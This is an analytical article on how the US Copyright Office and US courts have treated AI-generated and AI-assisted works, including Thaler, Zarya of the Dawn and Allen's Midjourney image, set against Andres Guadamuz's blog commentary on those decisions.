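# Andres Guadamuz on US Copyright Office decisions about AI-assisted works

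## The human authorship rule and Guadamuz's reading of the Thaler case

The US Copyright Office, which registers copyright claims and advises Congress, refuses to register works that a machine made on its own. Works that a person made with the help of AI are harder to judge, and the Office has largely dealt with them one application at a time. Andres Guadamuz has followed those decisions from Britain, where he is Reader in Intellectual Property Law at the University of Sussex and editor in chief of the *Journal of World Intellectual Property*, according to his university profile. His publication list includes an academic article on originality in AI-generated works from 2017, but most of his commentary on the Copyright Office is on his blog, TechnoLlama. The posts are short and informal, and he often writes them within days of the news, so they are less detailed than law journal articles.

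### What the Office decides, and by what rules

In the United States, an author owns the copyright in a work as soon as the work exists in some fixed form. Registration, the Copyright Office's recording of the claim, comes later and is optional. However, an author of a US work generally needs it before suing for infringement, as the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit explained in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). If the Office correctly refuses a work as something copyright does not cover, the work never had a copyright, as Judge Beryl Howell (2023) explained in the district court's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and anyone may copy it.

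An applicant who is refused registration can ask the Office to reconsider, then go to its Review Board, and then to court. The judge normally looks only at the record the Office had, and this limit defeated a good part of Thaler's case.

The modern test of originality comes from *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1991. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, compiled a directory of its subscribers, and Feist copied listings from it into a larger directory. The Court held that a work is original if its author created it independently and with at least slight creativity. Rural's alphabetical list of names, towns and numbers did not meet even this very low standard. The Court also rejected an older idea that labour alone can earn a copyright, so the work of compiling the list did not help Rural.

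Under *Feist*, compilers can still own the creative way they choose and order facts, though not the facts themselves. Lawyers call this selection, coordination and arrangement, and the protection leaves the underlying material free for others to use. It can apply even where the material has no human author. Howell cites *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra*, a 1997 case about a book said to contain the words of celestial beings. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found enough human creativity for a copyright because people had formulated the questions for the beings and then selected and arranged the answers. Lawyers use the case in arguments about image generators for this reason.

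The human authorship requirement is the rule that copyright protects only what a human being authored. The Copyright Act of 1976 protects "original works of authorship" but does not define "author". The Copyright Office added a requirement of human origin to its practice manual, the *Compendium*, in 1973, and under the current edition its staff refuse to register any work that no human created.

The rule goes back to *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884). Napoleon Sarony had photographed Oscar Wilde, and a lithographic company that copied the picture argued that a photograph has no author because a camera only records what is in front of it. The Supreme Court sided with Sarony because he had formed a mental conception of the picture and given it shape by posing his sitter, choosing the costume and draperies, and arranging the light. Howell considers human involvement and "ultimate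 creative control" the key to that result. Both sides of the AI debate can use the case, since the Court allowed copyright in a machine's output, but because of decisions a person had made before the exposure. Much of the later argument is about whether writing a prompt, the text instruction a user gives an AI system, resembles posing a sitter.

### An image with no claimed human author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, never asked the Office to consider that comparison. His image, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, dates from 2012, about a decade before image generators became popular. His company, Imagination Engines, describes how it was made in *Machine Generated Art*. Random cuts to the connections in a neural-network system called DABUS simulated a dying brain, and the damaged system produced this image and others. The company says that no human guided the image's formation. It also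 reports that a human had added a network of artificial memories of pain or pleasure to the system, which influenced its output.

On the application form, Thaler named the "Creativity Machine" as the author and himself as the claimant, and described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". According to the company, DABUS is an advanced version of the Creativity Machine. Thaler sought the copyright as a work made for hire, the doctrine under which an employer counts as the author of what an employee makes. Sources give different dates for the application, but the difference does not affect the case. The D.C. Circuit gives 19 May 2019, and the Review Board's final decision, excerpted in *No Copyright in AI-Created Works, Says Copyright Office* on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives 3 November 2018.

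The Office refused to register Thaler's image on 12 August 2019 and again on 30 March 2020, and its Review Board issued the final refusal on 14 February 2022. Each time he asked for reconsideration, Thaler agreed that the image lacked "traditional human authorship" but argued that the human authorship rule was unconstitutional and had no support in statute or case law. The Board found that the image was not a work made for hire because a machine cannot enter a contract, and that the work-for-hire doctrine in any case only determines who owns an existing copyright. It expressly declined to decide when human involvement in a machine-generated work would be enough for copyright, because Thaler had not claimed any.

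In court, Thaler told Howell that he had given the AI instructions and controlled it entirely. She replied that this contradicted everything he had told the Office and came too late. On 18 August 2023 she upheld the refusal and called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". She acknowledged that artists' use of AI would raise difficult questions about how much human input makes a user an author, but found that this case raised none of them.

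Howell had relied mostly on history and precedent. When the D.C. Circuit affirmed her ruling on 18 March 2025, the three judges built their argument from the text of the Act:

- Copyright vests in the author at once, so an author must be able to own property.
- The term usually runs for the author's life plus 70 years, and machines do not have lives in that sense.
- Certain rights pass to a widow, widower, children or grandchildren.
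- A transfer of ownership needs a signature.
- The Act refers to authors' nationality and domicile.
- Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions, and machines intend nothing.
- Wherever the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools that people own, use and repair.

Several of these provisions are weak on their own, and the judges more or less admitted it. Plenty of authors have no children. Married women in the nineteenth century could be authors although the law barred them from owning their copyrights, so the capacity to hold property cannot be essential either. The court claimed that the provisions taken together make sense only if authors are human. Thaler's best counterexample was the corporation, which can be an author under the work-made-for-hire rule. The judges replied that an employer is "considered" the author, a word Congress would hardly have needed if the employer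 simply were one. Thaler also warned that the rule would discourage creativity. The judges answered that machines do not respond to economic incentives, and that the people who use them can still seek copyright in works they make with AI's assistance.

On 12 May 2025 the full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case after no judge asked for a vote. Thaler petitioned the Supreme Court in October. According to SCOTUSblog's docket for *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the government waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response, and the government filed its opposition on 23 January 2026. The Court denied the petition on 2 March, although both sides of the AI authorship debate had asked it to clarify the law, as IPWatchdog reported in *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026).

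### What Guadamuz made of the Supreme Court's refusal

Many people mistook the denial for a ruling. One post on X, which had 10.5 million views when Guadamuz saw it, said the Court had ruled that artwork needs a human creator. Guadamuz begins his March 2026 reply, *A recent entry into paradise* on TechnoLlama, by correcting this procedural mistake. He is right that the Court only declined to take the case, in a two-word docket entry. Such a denial expresses no view of the decision below and sets no precedent; it makes the appeals court's judgment final for the parties.

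Guadamuz is a little less careful when he adds that *Thaler* "definitively establishes" the rule for the whole United States. A D.C. Circuit decision binds only the federal courts beneath it. But the Seventh Circuit had already held, in a case about a living garden, that authors must be human, and the Ninth Circuit had strongly implied it in the Urantia case and in one about a monkey's photographs of itself. No federal appeals court appears to have gone the other way. The rule is about as secure as it can be without a Supreme Court decision, which is probably all he meant.

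Guadamuz next argues that the case was narrow because Thaler had named a machine as sole author and claimed no human authorship. His reading depends mostly on this point, and the opinion supports it. The judges wrote that disputes over how much an AI contributed to a human author's work were "neither here nor there", since Thaler was arguing only for a work authored exclusively by a machine. The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* came to the same conclusion.

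Two details in the post need correcting. Guadamuz writes that Thaler "never gave the courts a chance" to consider how much human involvement is enough, but Thaler did argue on appeal that he was the author because he had made and used the machine. The judges declined to consider that argument because Howell had found it waived and Thaler had contested her finding in only one sentence of his opening brief. So the D.C. Circuit did not reject the theory that the person who builds and runs an autonomous system is the author of its output. Guadamuz also reports that, according to the application, Thaler selected the image from among the machine's outputs. Neither court quotes such a statement, and Howell describes an application in which he played no role at all. Selection is a human act, if perhaps a slight one, and mentioning it would have given the Office something to weigh, so the courts'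 account of the record fits Guadamuz's argument better than his own does.

He then names two questions that he thinks the judges deliberately avoided. One is whether the Constitution itself requires human authorship, as the Office had argued, because it lets Congress grant rights to "Authors". If the court had agreed, Congress could not have protected purely AI-generated works. Because the court relied only on the statute, Congress remains free to amend it. This account of the opinion is accurate, since the court expressly declined to decide the constitutional question and repeatedly directed Thaler's policy arguments to Congress.

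The other is the status of AI-assisted works, to which both a person and an AI system contributed. Guadamuz stresses that the human authorship requirement does not rule them out. The D.C. Circuit's wording is more generous than his. It requires only that the author be human, and says the author may be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". That phrase does not establish that anyone who operates an image generator gets a copyright, because the judges went on to mention the Office's refusal to protect a comic book's AI-generated images, noted that some people disagreed with such refusals, and took no side. A post on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, welcomed the ruling and gave the continued protection of assisted works as a reason to expect its practical effect to be "thin".

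Guadamuz's last legal point concerns deference. Federal courts often accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute until the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024. Thaler's lawyers had argued that the judges could therefore set the Office's view aside. Guadamuz considers the court's decision to interpret the Act for itself a small victory for them, though the court agreed with the Office. He is right that the judges cited *Loper Bright* and exercised their own judgment, but his account is incomplete because they also relied partly on the Office's history. The Office had raised the question of computer authorship in 1966 and adopted the human authorship requirement in 1973, and the judges inferred that Congress took over this settled meaning when it used the word "author" in 1976.

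The distinction could matter to later applicants because an inference about what Congress adopted in 1976 can support only positions that the Office held by then. The Office formed its views on prompts and image generators decades later, so a court following *Thaler* would have to find them persuasive on their merits.

Guadamuz sees the open question as how much human involvement is enough, and he looks to Jason Allen's lawsuit over another refused image to test it. He sees a consensus forming across jurisdictions that purely AI-generated works lack copyright while works with meaningful human input can have it, and cites Chinese courts, the Copyright Office's practice and section 9(3) of the UK's copyright statute. Section 9(3) is a poor example because it names an author for computer-generated works, which UK law defines as having no human author, and so protects the kind of work that Thaler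 could not register in the United States. Guadamuz doubts that any of the llama pictures he has made with AI would qualify for protection under the American rule.

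## The refusals of Zarya of the Dawn and Théâtre D'opéra Spatial

Unlike Stephen Thaler, who told the Copyright Office that no human had contributed to his picture, Kris Kashtanova and Jason Allen claimed to have contributed a great deal to theirs. Both used Midjourney, a program that turns prompts into pictures, and said they had entered hundreds of prompts to get what they wanted. The Office decided that neither had authored what Midjourney produced. Kashtanova still kept a narrower registration, and Allen could probably have had one if he had accepted the Office's terms.

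### The Zarya letter

*Zarya of the Dawn* is an 18-page graphic novel about a non-binary character's adventures in different worlds. Kashtanova, who uses they/them pronouns, wrote the text, generated the pictures with Midjourney, and cropped and arranged them into panels. They first obtained a registration on 15 September 2022, according to Cooley's *US Copyright Office Grants Limited Registration for AI-Generated Graphic Novel* (2023).

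The application for *Zarya of the Dawn* called the work a comic book, named Kashtanova as its author and did not mention AI. Mondaq's *US Copyright Office Partially Allows Registration of Work Having AI Generated Images* explains that the Office learned from Kashtanova's social media posts that they had used Midjourney, and concluded that the application was incorrect or at least incomplete. Morrison Foerster's *Copyright Office Denies Claim to Copyright in Generative AI Images* reports that Kashtanova had said on Instagram that they were "open" with the Office about how they made the book.

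On 28 October 2022 the Office warned that it would cancel the registration unless Kashtanova could show that the book was the product of human authorship. Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright* summarises the reply from Kashtanova's lawyers. They argued mainly that Midjourney had merely assisted Kashtanova, as any tool would. Failing that, they argued that the book qualified as a compilation, because Kashtanova had selected, coordinated and arranged its text and images.

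In its letter of 21 February 2023, the Office rejected the main argument but accepted the fallback. It would replace the certificate with a narrower one and keep the original effective date, according to passages of the letter quoted by The Fashion Law. According to Knowing Machines' *Registration of "Zarya of the Dawn"*, the new registration covers Kashtanova's text and the selection, coordination and arrangement of that text with the AI artwork. It does not cover the Midjourney images themselves. Copying whole pages of the comic would therefore probably infringe, but copying a single unedited picture without the words probably would not.

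The Office excluded the images because Kashtanova had not controlled how they turned out. In the letter that Creative Commons quotes, the Office wrote that a person who writes prompts does not "actually form" the images and is not the "master mind" behind them. The Supreme Court had used similar language about photographers in Sarony's case. Midjourney turns random visual noise into a picture, guided by the prompt and by what it learned from its training data, so one prompt can produce many different pictures.

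The US Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief from Allen's later lawsuit, includes an example from the Zarya correspondence. Someone had asked Midjourney for a happy white bunny with low ears on a rainbow background. Of the four bunnies it generated, several had upright ears, one was missing an ear, and at least one looked unhappy.

Kashtanova had also edited some of the images by hand. According to Manatt, the Office considered the changes to Zarya's lips and mouth too minor to count as authorship. But it accepted that edits to individual images could be human authorship, and said the new certificate would not exclude such edits. The Office also limited its reasoning to Midjourney, writing that other AI tools might "operate differently", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *US Copyright Office Allows Registration of Artistic Work*.

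### The dispute over predictability

One of Kashtanova's lawyers, Van Lindberg, objected within days in IPWatchdog's *Recognizing AI-Assisted Art* (2023). He argued that copyright requires only a "modicum of creativity", but the Office had instead asked whether Kashtanova could predict the output. He cited Jackson Pollock, who could not predict exactly how his paint would drip; John Cage's *4'33"*, whose sounds come entirely from the audience and the surroundings; and photographers who have taken famous pictures by mistake and still own the copyright.

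Lindberg also thought the Office had misunderstood the technology. He pointed out that anyone who asks Midjourney for a "cute purple dinosaur" gets a purple dinosaur, not a motorcycle, and that an artist who adds instructions about lighting, content and layout has even more control. He saw no reason it should matter that Midjourney generates these elements while a camera captures them.

The Office had partly answered him in the letter, where it required control over the image as well as some creativity. It answered more fully in its 2026 brief, which softened its position. In 2023 it had written that unpredictable output made Midjourney "different for copyright purposes" from artists' other tools. In 2026 it told the court that randomness is "not itself a bar to registration" and only shows how much of the expression came from Midjourney. This argument is better because it no longer implies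 that an artist must foresee the result.

The brief's best example is the three-word prompt "celadon owl pitcher". Midjourney returned twelve pictures of green ceramic pitchers shaped like owls, which differed in the shape of the pitcher, the shade of green and the colour of the eyes. Midjourney usually produces what the prompt names but varies how it looks, and Lindberg's dinosaur is consistent with this. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, so the predictable part of the result is mostly something nobody could own.

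The Office has the stronger case for short prompts. Longer prompts are a harder case because each added detail leaves less to the machine. The Office replied that Midjourney often left out details in prompts. One user asked for an elderly, curly-haired hologram of a woman inside a Star Trek spaceship, and got a generic science-fiction setting and a woman who was not elderly. Midjourney's documentation advised against long prompts and warned that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake.

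Pollock is the weaker of Lindberg's examples from art, because he threw the paint himself and the Office accepts that a person's own expression can be original even when it is accidental. The lucky photograph is a better example, because the photographer did not make what the camera happened to catch. The Office answered that a photographer's copyright does not cover everything in the frame. It cited *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television*, in which a federal appeals court found that the copyright in a photograph of a father carrying his daughter did not cover their pose, their clothes or the church behind them.

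### The Théâtre decision

Allen applied to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* on 21 September 2022, six days after Kashtanova's registration date. He too named himself as the only author and did not mention AI. But his picture had won the Colorado State Fair's annual fine art competition and was already known as an AI image, so the examiner asked him how he had made it, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Registration to Award-Winning Work Made with Midjourney* (2023).

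Allen said he had entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney returned four candidate images each time. He picked one, used the "variations" feature to make four more images similar in style and composition, and chose one of those. He then enlarged it with Midjourney's upscaler, corrected flaws and adjusted details in Adobe Photoshop, and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI.

He would not show the Office his prompts. He said revealing them could be like explaining a magic trick, which seems less impressive once people know how it works. He described them only in general terms, saying they covered the subject, type of scene, tone, composition, use of colour, style or era, and how lifelike the picture should be.

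The examiner thought the finished picture showed that Allen had added "new creative authorship" to Midjourney's image. The Office was willing to consider registering that contribution if Allen filed a disclaimer, a statement excluding the material he had not authored. The disclaimer could be short and did not have to list tools or proportions. Allen found the requirement "troubling" and declined because he wanted to register the whole picture.

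The Office refused Allen's application on 13 December 2022 and again on 6 June 2023, according to the timeline in McBrayer's *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection*. Its Review Board issued the final refusal on 5 September 2023. The Board found that the work contained more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material and the Midjourney image remained "in substantial form" in the final work, a phrase that Akin Gump's *United States Copyright Office Denies Copyright to Award-Winning Art (Again)* (2023) also quotes. Since Allen would not disclaim this material, the Board could not register the work as submitted.

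The Board treated the 624 prompts as evidence against Allen. It reasoned that Midjourney does not follow prompts as direct instructions, so a user may need hundreds of attempts to get a satisfactory image, and that this seemed to have happened to Allen. The inference is plausible but not conclusive, because an artist with a precise picture in mind might also try hundreds of times if every result fell short of it. The prompts would have helped to distinguish these cases, but Allen had withheld them.

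The Board never decided whether the Photoshop work was creative enough for copyright. It wrote that if Allen disclaimed the AI material, he could file a new application and explain why his changes qualified. The Office went further in its 2026 brief and said that it "would have issued" a certificate if he had complied, though elsewhere in the brief it said only that he "likely" could have registered the work.

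### Allen v. Perlmutter

On 26 September 2024, Allen sued the Office and its head, Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter, in the federal district court in Colorado. He asked the court to declare the image eligible for registration and said that infringement had "crushed" his ability to make money from it, as IPWatchdog's *Author of AI-Generated Work Rejected by Copyright Office Says Lack of Protection* (2024) reports. The case is before Judge William J. Martínez, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*.

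On 25 August 2025 Allen asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and compared his use of AI to photography. Sarony counted as the author of his photograph even though he had used a camera and human assistants. Allen said that he too had begun with a mental conception and used more than 600 prompts to realise it. His other arguments, which IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) sets out, included these:

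- The creativity requirement is extremely low, and a picture that "literally won a state art competition" must meet it.
- Unintended results are a normal part of making art and have never prevented copyright.
- The Copyright Act does not restrict the tools an author may use, so the Office has no business policing methods.
- The Office's test, applied consistently, would invalidate the copyright in many works it has already registered.
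- The test limits authorship in a way the Constitution does not allow.

Professor Edward Lee filed a brief in support of the motion on 3 September 2025, according to Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler*.

The Office replied on 16 January 2026 and asked for summary judgment in its favour. It pointed out that it had never found the picture uncreative, so the prize was irrelevant. It also agreed that using a machine does not disqualify anyone. The dispute was over who had made the creative decisions visible in the picture. The Office saw nothing in Allen's description of his prompts that was equivalent to the way Sarony had staged his photograph.

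The Office cited *Meshwerks v. Toyota*, an opinion that Neil Gorsuch wrote for the Tenth Circuit before he joined the Supreme Court. He explained that copyright protects a photograph only to the extent that it reflects the photographer's own decisions about elements such as pose, lighting and background. Colorado is in the Tenth Circuit, so Judge Martínez has to follow that court's precedents.

The Office preferred to compare Allen to an art collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and rejects several versions before accepting one, which doesn't make the collector the painter. Courts have likewise denied authorship to a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do, and to a builder who gave a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan to the firm that drew it up. But an author can leave the physical work to others. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber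 of Commerce*, a man who assembled a set of maps and directed a printer in detail could be the author of the resulting map, because the printer only had to transcribe what he had specified.

Prompting falls between the collector and the mapmaker, and for the Midjourney of 2022 the Office is probably right to place it nearer the collector. Allen did not claim to have specified the number of figures, their dresses or the position of the light sources, so Midjourney must have supplied much of this. However, he cited a claim in a law review article that Sarony had relied on assistants to stage the scene and operate the camera, which would make Sarony's role look more like giving instructions. The Office answered that the Supreme Court had not considered any contributions by assistants. That is a fair reading of the precedent, but it does not settle how the Court would have treated a photographer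 who only gave directions.

Allen also argued that an artist can adopt an accident as his own. He relied on *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts*, a 1951 case about engravings of old paintings, in which the judges suggested that an engraver startled by thunder could claim the resulting slip of the hand. The Office replied that the slip would still be the engraver's work, whereas Allen wanted to adopt the work of a machine. Allen had conceded that choosing a shell on the beach may not make someone its owner.

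The Office told the court that at each stage Allen could only accept a whole image or reject it and try again, which seems to understate what he did. The variations feature let him choose an image and get new ones based on its style and composition, so at least one of his choices influenced the images that followed. This was still selection, though, and it gave him no direct control over any particular detail.

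The Office also said that the case does not concern newer models, released from early 2025, that let users revise an image step by step in plain English. So even a clear win for the Office would not settle how copyright applies when someone tells a current system to move one figure and dim one lamp but keep everything else the same.

The judge may decide the case on the disclaimer requirement without reaching these issues. The Office said Allen hardly mentioned the requirement in his motion and asked the judge to treat the omission as a concession. It argued that it could require a disclaimer if more than a trivial part of the picture came from Midjourney, and could refuse the application without one. To win on this point, Allen would need to show either that he authored the Midjourney image or that the Office could not require him to exclude it.

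The standard of review favours the Office too. *Loper Bright* ended judicial deference to agencies' legal interpretations, so the judge must interpret the word "author" for himself. But the Office argued that its findings about how Midjourney works are findings of fact, which a court should accept if substantial evidence supports them, and that *Loper Bright* does not apply when an agency applies a settled legal standard to such facts. The argument is convenient for the Office because much of the disagreement is about whether controlling a subject and a style amounts to controlling expression, which is at least partly a legal question. If Allen wins anyway, the Office says the judge can only order it to reconsider the application, not to register the picture.

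McBrayer expected a decision in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending on 28 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and there appears to have been no ruling since.

### Guadamuz on the two works

Guadamuz discussed both works in a few sentences of a February 2025 TechnoLlama post about AI authorship in China, the UK and the United States. He explained that "isolated developments" on authorship had not warranted a full post and that he had mostly shared updates on social media. His remarks on the two works are too brief to show what he thinks of the Office's reasoning on control, predictability or disclaimers.

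Guadamuz did not expect Thaler or Allen to succeed in court, but thought that "perhaps Allen has a better shot", depending on the facts. The D.C. Circuit ruled against Thaler the following month, as Guadamuz expected. He did not say which facts he had in mind for Allen. The obvious candidates are what Allen's prompts specified and how much he changed in Photoshop, but the record contains little about the prompts because Allen kept them to himself.

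Guadamuz also suggested that Allen's case might be the first test of whether courts will accept the Office's approach to AI-assisted works, which the Office had just restated in a report. That description is reasonable, since Thaler's earlier court case left the question open.

Guadamuz mainly objects to how people understood the decisions. He wrote that the setbacks for Kashtanova, Thaler and Allen "led everyone to assume" that no AI work could have copyright, and that few people had noticed the Office registering other works made with AI. "Everyone" is an exaggeration and he cites nobody, but the viral misreading of the Supreme Court's order in 2026 suggests that the mistake is common. He also lists *Zarya* among the works that the Office refused to register, which is not quite right, because Kashtanova received a replacement certificate. That certificate is good evidence for his point,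 since it protects a book full of AI images but excludes the images themselves.

Guadamuz was also sarcastic about the assumption that "US law applies everywhere". The Office's decisions concern registration under an American statute. The same post describes a Chinese court that recognised copyright in an image a user had made with Stable Diffusion, another image generator, so an artist refused registration in the US may still have copyright in China.

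## The Copyright Office's guidance and how much human input Guadamuz thinks is enough

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) on how applicants should handle AI material took effect on 16 March 2023, about three weeks after the Office narrowed Kashtanova's registration. By then some applicants had named an AI system as author or co-author, and others had mentioned AI only in a title or in the acknowledgments.

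### Disclosure and disclaimers

The Office starts by asking whether the work is basically a human's, with the computer as an assisting instrument, or whether a machine conceived and executed the parts that normally make someone an author. It first asked this question in 1965. The answer depends on how the tool works and how the applicant used it, so examiners decide case by case.

The Office did decide in advance that someone who types only a prompt and gets back a complex text, picture or piece of music is not its author, because a prompt works like instructions to a commissioned artist. The Office's example was a request for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user can expect a Shakespearean poem that mentions copyright, but the machine determines the rhymes, words and structure. Follow-up requests give the user more influence, but the machine still determines how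 they are carried out.

Applicants must disclose AI-generated content and briefly explain what a human contributed. They claim the human part in one field of the form and disclaim the AI part in another, unless the AI part is trivial. Anyone unsure how to divide the work can state that it contains AI-generated material, and the Office will follow up. People who already hold a registration for such a work should correct it. If they don't, the Office may cancel the registration, and a court may disregard it if the owner knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused registration had it known the truth.

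All this relies on applicants' honesty. Guadamuz wrote on TechnoLlama in February 2025 that there are no "copyright police" checking where every picture or text came from. He thought commercial users were either avoiding AI or using it without saying so.

### Why the Office does not count prompts

The U.S. Copyright Office explained its position more fully in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), after a consultation that drew more than 10,000 comments. Its main argument is that a prompt supplies only an idea, which the system turns into particular words or shapes. A detailed prompt may contain expression and even have its own copyright as a piece of writing. But that gives the user no rights in the output, because the user does not control how the system processes the prompt.

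The Office tested this on Gemini, Google's chatbot. The prompt asked for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe in stormy weather, and included a string of terms for lighting, focus and style. Gemini produced the cat and the pipe but left out the "highly detailed wood" the prompt requested. It also filled in everything the prompt had not mentioned, such as the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and put the newspaper in a human hand.

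When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat, but the details Gemini filled in are better evidence that users lack control. Midjourney users can make a repeated prompt return nearly identical images by fixing a starting number called a "seed", but that does not mean they designed the cat's face. The Office accepted this in 2025, a year before its brief against Allen.

The Office also compared prompters to people who commission works, as it later did with Allen. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, a nonprofit organisation conceived a sculpture and asked an artist to make it. The Supreme Court found that the artist was an author, and the D.C. Circuit treated the organisation's detailed suggestions as unprotectable ideas. The Office thinks a prompter has a weaker claim to authorship than such a client, who can at least oversee and understand a human artist's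 work.

Under *Feist*, hard work does not earn copyright, so the hours a user spends revising prompts are irrelevant. In the Office's view, each new prompt only "re-rolls" the dice, giving the user more outputs to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. Choosing one of those outputs is not authorship. Professor Daniel Gervais compared it to walking into a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset and finding one.

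Some commenters disagreed. An association of Christian publishers compared a user who keeps prompting to a painter who keeps dabbing at the canvas until it looks right. Professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that users should count as authors if they give enough detail for the output to reflect their original conception.

The dice comparison fits someone who keeps resubmitting the same prompt better than someone who looks at the cat, asks for a tabby with its left paw on the newspaper, and gets one. The second person has settled two details that the machine had chosen before. The Office would answer that the machine still draws the paw. But a printer produced the maps in *Andrien*, and the man who gave him exact directions was still their author. So the disagreement is about how much a machine can add before its user stops being the author. The Office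 accepts that AI systems might one day follow instructions so closely that their part becomes mechanical, and it limited its conclusion to "current generally available technology". It added that progress could also reduce users' control, since some systems already rewrite prompts before acting on them.

### What the Office will register

A person can own the copyright in part of an AI-assisted work in three ways: by feeding in their own work that remains perceptible in the output, by creatively modifying the output, or by creatively selecting and arranging AI material.

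Kashtanova used the first of these for *Rose Enigma*. They drew a masked face with roses by hand and had an AI system turn it into a realistic picture. The Office registered what was still visible of the drawing, including the outline of the mask, the position of the nose and mouth, and the arrangement of the stems and leaves. Kashtanova disclaimed the rest, including the lighting and the three-dimensional lips. *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* (Ladhani, 2026) reports that the Office refused to register Ankit Sahni's *Suryast*. Sahni gave an AI painting app his own photograph and told it to apply the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused because it could no longer distinguish his photograph in the result.

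A person who modifies an AI output can hold copyright in the changes but not in the AI-generated material. The U.S. Copyright Office pointed to tools such as Midjourney's Vary Region, which lets a user mark part of a picture and regenerate only that part with a new prompt. In Midjourney's demonstration, a trail through a meadow becomes a stream. The Office said such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let users control the selection and placement of individual elements. It will decide case by case whether the changes are creative enough for copyright.

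Part of the *Zarya* registration survived because the arrangement was creative. The Office usually wants more than two or three elements before it will register an arrangement. A larger human work also keeps its copyright when it includes AI material. A film with AI-generated backgrounds has copyright as a film, even if the backgrounds alone do not.

On 30 January 2025 the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture made entirely of AI-generated material. It had released its report the day before, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025). The picture came from Invoke, a company that sells AI image software. According to Patry Copyright Blog's *Cheese and AI* (2025), Invoke's chief executive, Kent Keirsey, generated three images from a prompt that included "spaghetti noodle hair", picked one and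 enlarged it. He then used inpainting, which regenerates one region of a picture and preserves the rest, more than 35 times in about ten minutes. The additions included a third eye, internal organs and the melting cheese.

The Office had first refused to register the picture for lack of human authorship. Invoke then sent more evidence, including a time-lapse video, as Professor Edward Lee reported in *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on "selection, coordination, and arrangement"* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). Patry thought that the changes to the image were slight and that the Office had reversed its decision because Invoke could document Keirsey's choices.

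Invoke (2025) claimed the selection, coordination and arrangement of the inpainted parts, but not the parts themselves. Copying the whole composition would therefore probably infringe, while copying only the slice of cheese probably would not. Invoke called the outcome a "landmark ruling", which helps promote its software but is not quite accurate, because the Office registered a claim and no court appears to have tested it.

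Lee welcomed the registration but called the Office's distinction between prompts and inpainting false, because people also inpaint by writing prompts. He conceded that inpainting gives more direct control over individual elements. That control can explain why the Office treats the two differently, but the difference is one of degree. If 35 short prompts aimed at chosen regions can amount to authorship, one long prompt that put the same things in the same places should in principle count too. The Office's best reply is that the systems it examined did not follow long prompts that closely.

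Ladhani says Keirsey erased and edited parts of the picture manually, and thinks he would probably have fallen short if he had simply told the AI to make the changes. Invoke itself mentions only regenerating regions and choosing among the results, which sounds closer to telling the AI to make the changes, but the Office still registered the picture.

### Guadamuz's threshold

In a TechnoLlama post published by 8 February 2025, Guadamuz wrote that the Office's report "seems to have upset almost everyone" but followed the Office's existing practice. Invoke did not announce its registration until 10 February, so he did not discuss that example.

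Guadamuz does not say who was upset. Lee objected to how the Office treated prompts, but David Newhoff, who defends strong copyright on his blog The Illusion of More, thought the guidance was sound. Most people who commented on the issue had also told the Office that existing law was adequate. Guadamuz's point about practice is better supported, since the Office had set out the same position on prompts, modification and arrangement in 2023.

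As evidence, Guadamuz cites the Office's statement that it had registered "hundreds of works" involving AI, which he describes as works "generated with" AI. The Office said more narrowly that the works "incorporate" AI-generated material, and the registrations cover what the human author contributed. A novel with one AI illustration would qualify. The figure is also small compared with the roughly half a million applications the Office receives each year. The statement supports Guadamuz's point that using AI does not rule out registration, but it does not show that the Office had recognised copyright in hundreds of AI-generated images.

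Guadamuz thinks a work with "enough human intervention, enough of a creative spark" "could be protected", and he was "very glad" to see the law moving that way. He says complex prompts can meet this threshold, "as has been shown in the Liu case in China", and so can extensive editing and selection of outputs. He also says the selection, modification, editing and arrangement listed by the Office "may be enough". He doubted that his llama pictures would qualify, and ended the post by generating another with the prompt "A llama thinking about the future". He has made thousands of AI images, has never wanted to claim copyright in them, and invites readers to copy them.

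Guadamuz's example of complex prompts goes beyond what the Office accepts. He knew this, because earlier in the same post he correctly reports the Office's view that prompts alone are not enough. He was summing up developments in several countries, so he probably did not mean that a complex prompt would be enough in the United States.

### The Chinese and English cases

In *Li v Liu*, the Chinese case about a Stable Diffusion image, Mr Li posted his picture online and Ms Liu used it in a blog post without permission. The Beijing Internet Court ruled for Li in November 2023. It found that the picture reflected his intellectual contribution and aesthetic choices, and that he, rather than the AI service or its developers, was the author.

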